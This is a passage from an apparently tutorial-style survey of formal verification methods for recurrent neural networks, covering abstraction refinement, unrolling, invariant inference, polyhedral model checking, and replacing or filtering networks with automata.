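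We can do this by hand for the network that computes h' = h/2 + x/2. Suppose it accepts a word when h ≥ 0.6, and every accepted word is required to contain at least two 1s. We start with two regions, h < 0.6 and h ≥ 0.6. On the symbol 1, values from 0 to 0.6 move to values from 0.5 to 0.8, so the lower region needs transitions to both regions. The automaton then accepts the word 1, which violates the requirement. This counterexample is spurious because the real value of h after 1 is 0.5.

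To refine the automaton, we split the lower region at 0.2, since a 1 takes h to 0.6 or more exactly when h was at least 0.2:

| Region | Values of h | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (start) | 0 to below 0.2 | low | middle |
| Middle | 0.2 to below 0.6 | low or middle | high |
| High (accepting) | 0.6 to 1 | middle | high |

The automaton accepts a word if at least one possible path ends in the high region. Every such path starts in the low region and needs one 1 to reach the middle region and another to reach the high region. The requirement therefore holds for words of every length. The automaton accepts some words that the network rejects, such as 1001, but these contain two 1s and don't affect the proof.

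The grids in DeepCruiser and DeepStellar do not support such a proof, because they include only recorded transitions. If none of the recorded words in this example contained more than one 1, h would never have exceeded 0.5. The recorded model would then have no accepting state and would satisfy even the requirement that no word be accepted, although the network accepts 11. More recordings would correct this error, but they cannot show that no transition is missing.

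The hand calculation is hard to extend to realistic networks. With 100 hidden values, even two intervals per value give 2¹⁰⁰ regions. Calculated bounds also tend to be wider than the set of values the network can reach, and in a recurrent network the excess can grow with each step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same cycle of spurious counterexamples and refinement for feed-forward networks, where a smaller network that over-approximates the original replaces it.

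#### Refinement for recurrent networks

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) apply refinement to recurrent networks without building an automaton. They try to prove that a network's classification of one numeric sequence stays the same if every input in the sequence changes by at most ε. They calculate a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of every other class. If the lower bound is higher than all the upper bounds, no such change can alter the classification.

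The bounds are loose when the input to a ReLU unit could be either negative or positive. For an input between −0.04 and 0.09, the method bounds the ReLU function from above with a straight line. At zero, this line gives about 0.028, where the correct value is 0. Splitting the range at zero removes the error for this unit, because ReLU is linear on each side. In an illustrative example, the proof initially fails because the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and its closest rival has an upper bound of 0.21. After the split, the proof succeeds because the correct class's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound in both cases (0.23 versus 0.19 in one and 0.27 versus 0.17 in the other).

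Each split can double the number of cases. Lin and Hong therefore split only the units that seem to influence the result most. Their main tests used networks with 16 to 128 hidden units and sequences of 8 to 45 steps. For each of 50 images that the network read as a sequence, they increased ε in steps of 0.001 until the method failed without refinement, and then tried refinement at that value. With 64 hidden units, refinement succeeded for this many images:

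| Steps in the sequence | ReLU network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

A success shows only that refinement can prove robustness for an ε at least 0.001 larger than before, a modest gain. The decline with length matters more for verification, since the aim is usually to cover long inputs. The method also worked on small LSTMs, with 4 to 32 hidden units and at most seven steps. A network may still be robust if the method fails to prove it.

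### Proofs from the weights

Other methods also work directly with the network's weights. They are particularly useful for numeric inputs, where even short sequences have too many possible values to try them all. The interval theorem of Spieker and colleagues also gives bounds that are certain to hold, but it uses a model's output probabilities and covers one input at a time.

#### Unrolling the network

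Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, replace a recurrent network with a feed-forward network that contains one copy of the recurrent layer for each step. The two networks compute exactly the same function for a fixed number of steps. They then express the network, its environment and the negated requirement as linear constraints, with a binary variable for each ReLU unit indicating whether its input is positive. If a solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample; otherwise, the requirement holds.

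The method can check that a condition holds after exactly k steps, or that one condition holds until another becomes true within k steps. It always gives a correct answer for the chosen k, but does not cover longer runs. It requires ReLU units and an environment described by linear constraints.

Akintunde and colleagues tested a controller with 16 hidden units, designed to keep a pendulum upright. For each run length of up to eight steps, they checked whether the pendulum could end up too far to the left. With the faster of two ways of unrolling the network, each eight-step check took about 0.7 seconds, although one seven-step check took 32 seconds. With the other, the eight-step checks took four to twelve minutes. In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the controller keeps pushing it left until it passes the limit after three steps.

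The proofs and counterexamples apply to an approximation of the pendulum, since the researchers replaced its equations of motion with a ReLU network. One should therefore test any counterexample on the original simulation, and a proof does not fully carry over unless one also bounds the approximation error.

#### Inferring an invariant

Each extra step makes the unrolled network larger, and the time to verify a feed-forward network can grow exponentially with its size. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) avoid unrolling the network by looking for an invariant, a statement about the memory that is true at the start and remains true after every step.

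Their example is a network with one memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step, the network computes ReLU(m + x), outputs the result and stores it as the new m. Each input x lies between −3 and 3, and the property to prove is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1) at the beginning of step t. It holds at step 1 because m is 0. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

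For larger networks, a program searches for linear upper and lower bounds of this kind on every memory value. It then treats the memory as an ordinary input that can take any value within the bounds, which leaves a feed-forward network of almost the original size. This network over-approximates the recurrent one, so any property proved for it also holds for the recurrent network, but a counterexample may use memory values that the recurrent network never reaches.

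The researchers tested six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each had about 220 neurons but only one or two recurrent layers, with two to eight memory values each. Of 2,850 robustness queries on sequences of 2 to 20 steps, the program proved 1,919, or 67%, and could not decide the rest. Half of the queries took less than 5.4 seconds, and the slowest took 95 minutes. On a smaller network, the program answered a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling program by Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

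These queries are narrower than full robustness for speech. Each one started from a recording that was constant over time and checked only whether the second most likely speaker could overtake the first if the inputs changed by at most 0.01. A proof therefore does not rule out a third speaker overtaking both. The method also proved less for longer sequences, because its linear bounds keep widening with time while the real memory values usually do not. It covers only simple ReLU networks, and Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

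#### Following polyhedra through the network

A polyhedron is a region with flat sides, described by linear inequalities. If the possible inputs form a polyhedron, the possible outputs of a ReLU network form a finite collection of polyhedra, which a program can calculate step by step. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liang, Liu and colleagues use this calculation to check requirements in an extension of LTLf that can compare numbers at different steps.

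The number of corners grows rapidly during the calculation, so the program encloses complicated polyhedra in larger ones with fewer corners. This reduced the time for one check from 15.4 to 1.2 seconds. Because the larger polyhedra include impossible outputs, the program traces an apparent violation back to the inputs to check whether a real sequence causes it.

One requirement was that a network should assign every increasing sequence of three inputs to its second class. The network violated it, and only 17.4% of the outputs complied. Another network fully satisfied a different requirement on three-step sequences. Such percentages are estimates from random sampling, whereas a proof that a requirement holds is exact. Liang and colleagues cover only ReLU networks and inputs of bounded length, and they list other architectures, unbounded lengths and larger networks as future work. Their method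 also does not yet account for the rounding errors of real computers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs.

### Replacing or filtering the network

When the extracted automaton replaces the network, requirements proved for the automaton hold for the deployed system, but performance may drop if the automaton matches the network poorly.

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), Carr, Jansen and Topcu train a recurrent network as a controller for a POMDP, a model of an environment that the controller can observe only in part. The controller must rely on its memory for the rest. They extract a finite-state controller from the network and use a model checker to test whether it meets the requirement in a finite model of the environment. If it doesn't, they give the controller more memory or retrain the network on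 the situations that caused the violation.

The final controller came within 2% of the best benchmark values. This suggests that the loss of performance can be small, at least for tasks that have a finite model of the environment. The guarantee also depends on that model, so the controller may still violate the requirement if the real environment behaves in ways the model excludes.

For classifiers, the change in accuracy from replacing a network with an extracted automaton varies much more. Some automata extracted for the Tomita grammars were more accurate than their networks on long words, while the last one extracted for the e-mail network was hardly better than guessing. Before replacing a network, a developer should therefore measure the automaton's accuracy on labelled data as well as its fidelity to the network.

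If a classifier's accepted words must meet a requirement, a simpler solution is to run the requirement's DFA alongside the network and accept a word only if both accept it. In the shop, the combined system would reject aeb even if the network accepted it, and it could never accept a session that breaks the cart rule. This guarantee is exact and needs no extraction, only one table lookup per symbol. If the rule is right, the DFA never rejects a word that should be accepted. For a positive specification, the system can instead accept every word that the specification's DFA accepts, even if the network rejects it.

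The filter corrects only errors that the requirement describes. If the network accepts aeb because it ignores what happens when a customer empties the cart, it may also misjudge sessions that the cart rule allows. Extraction and testing are still useful for finding the cause. Filtering is harder for a controller, because it may be too late to prevent damage by the time an action visibly breaks a rule. A controller's filter has to block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable, and it needs a model of the environment to identify them.
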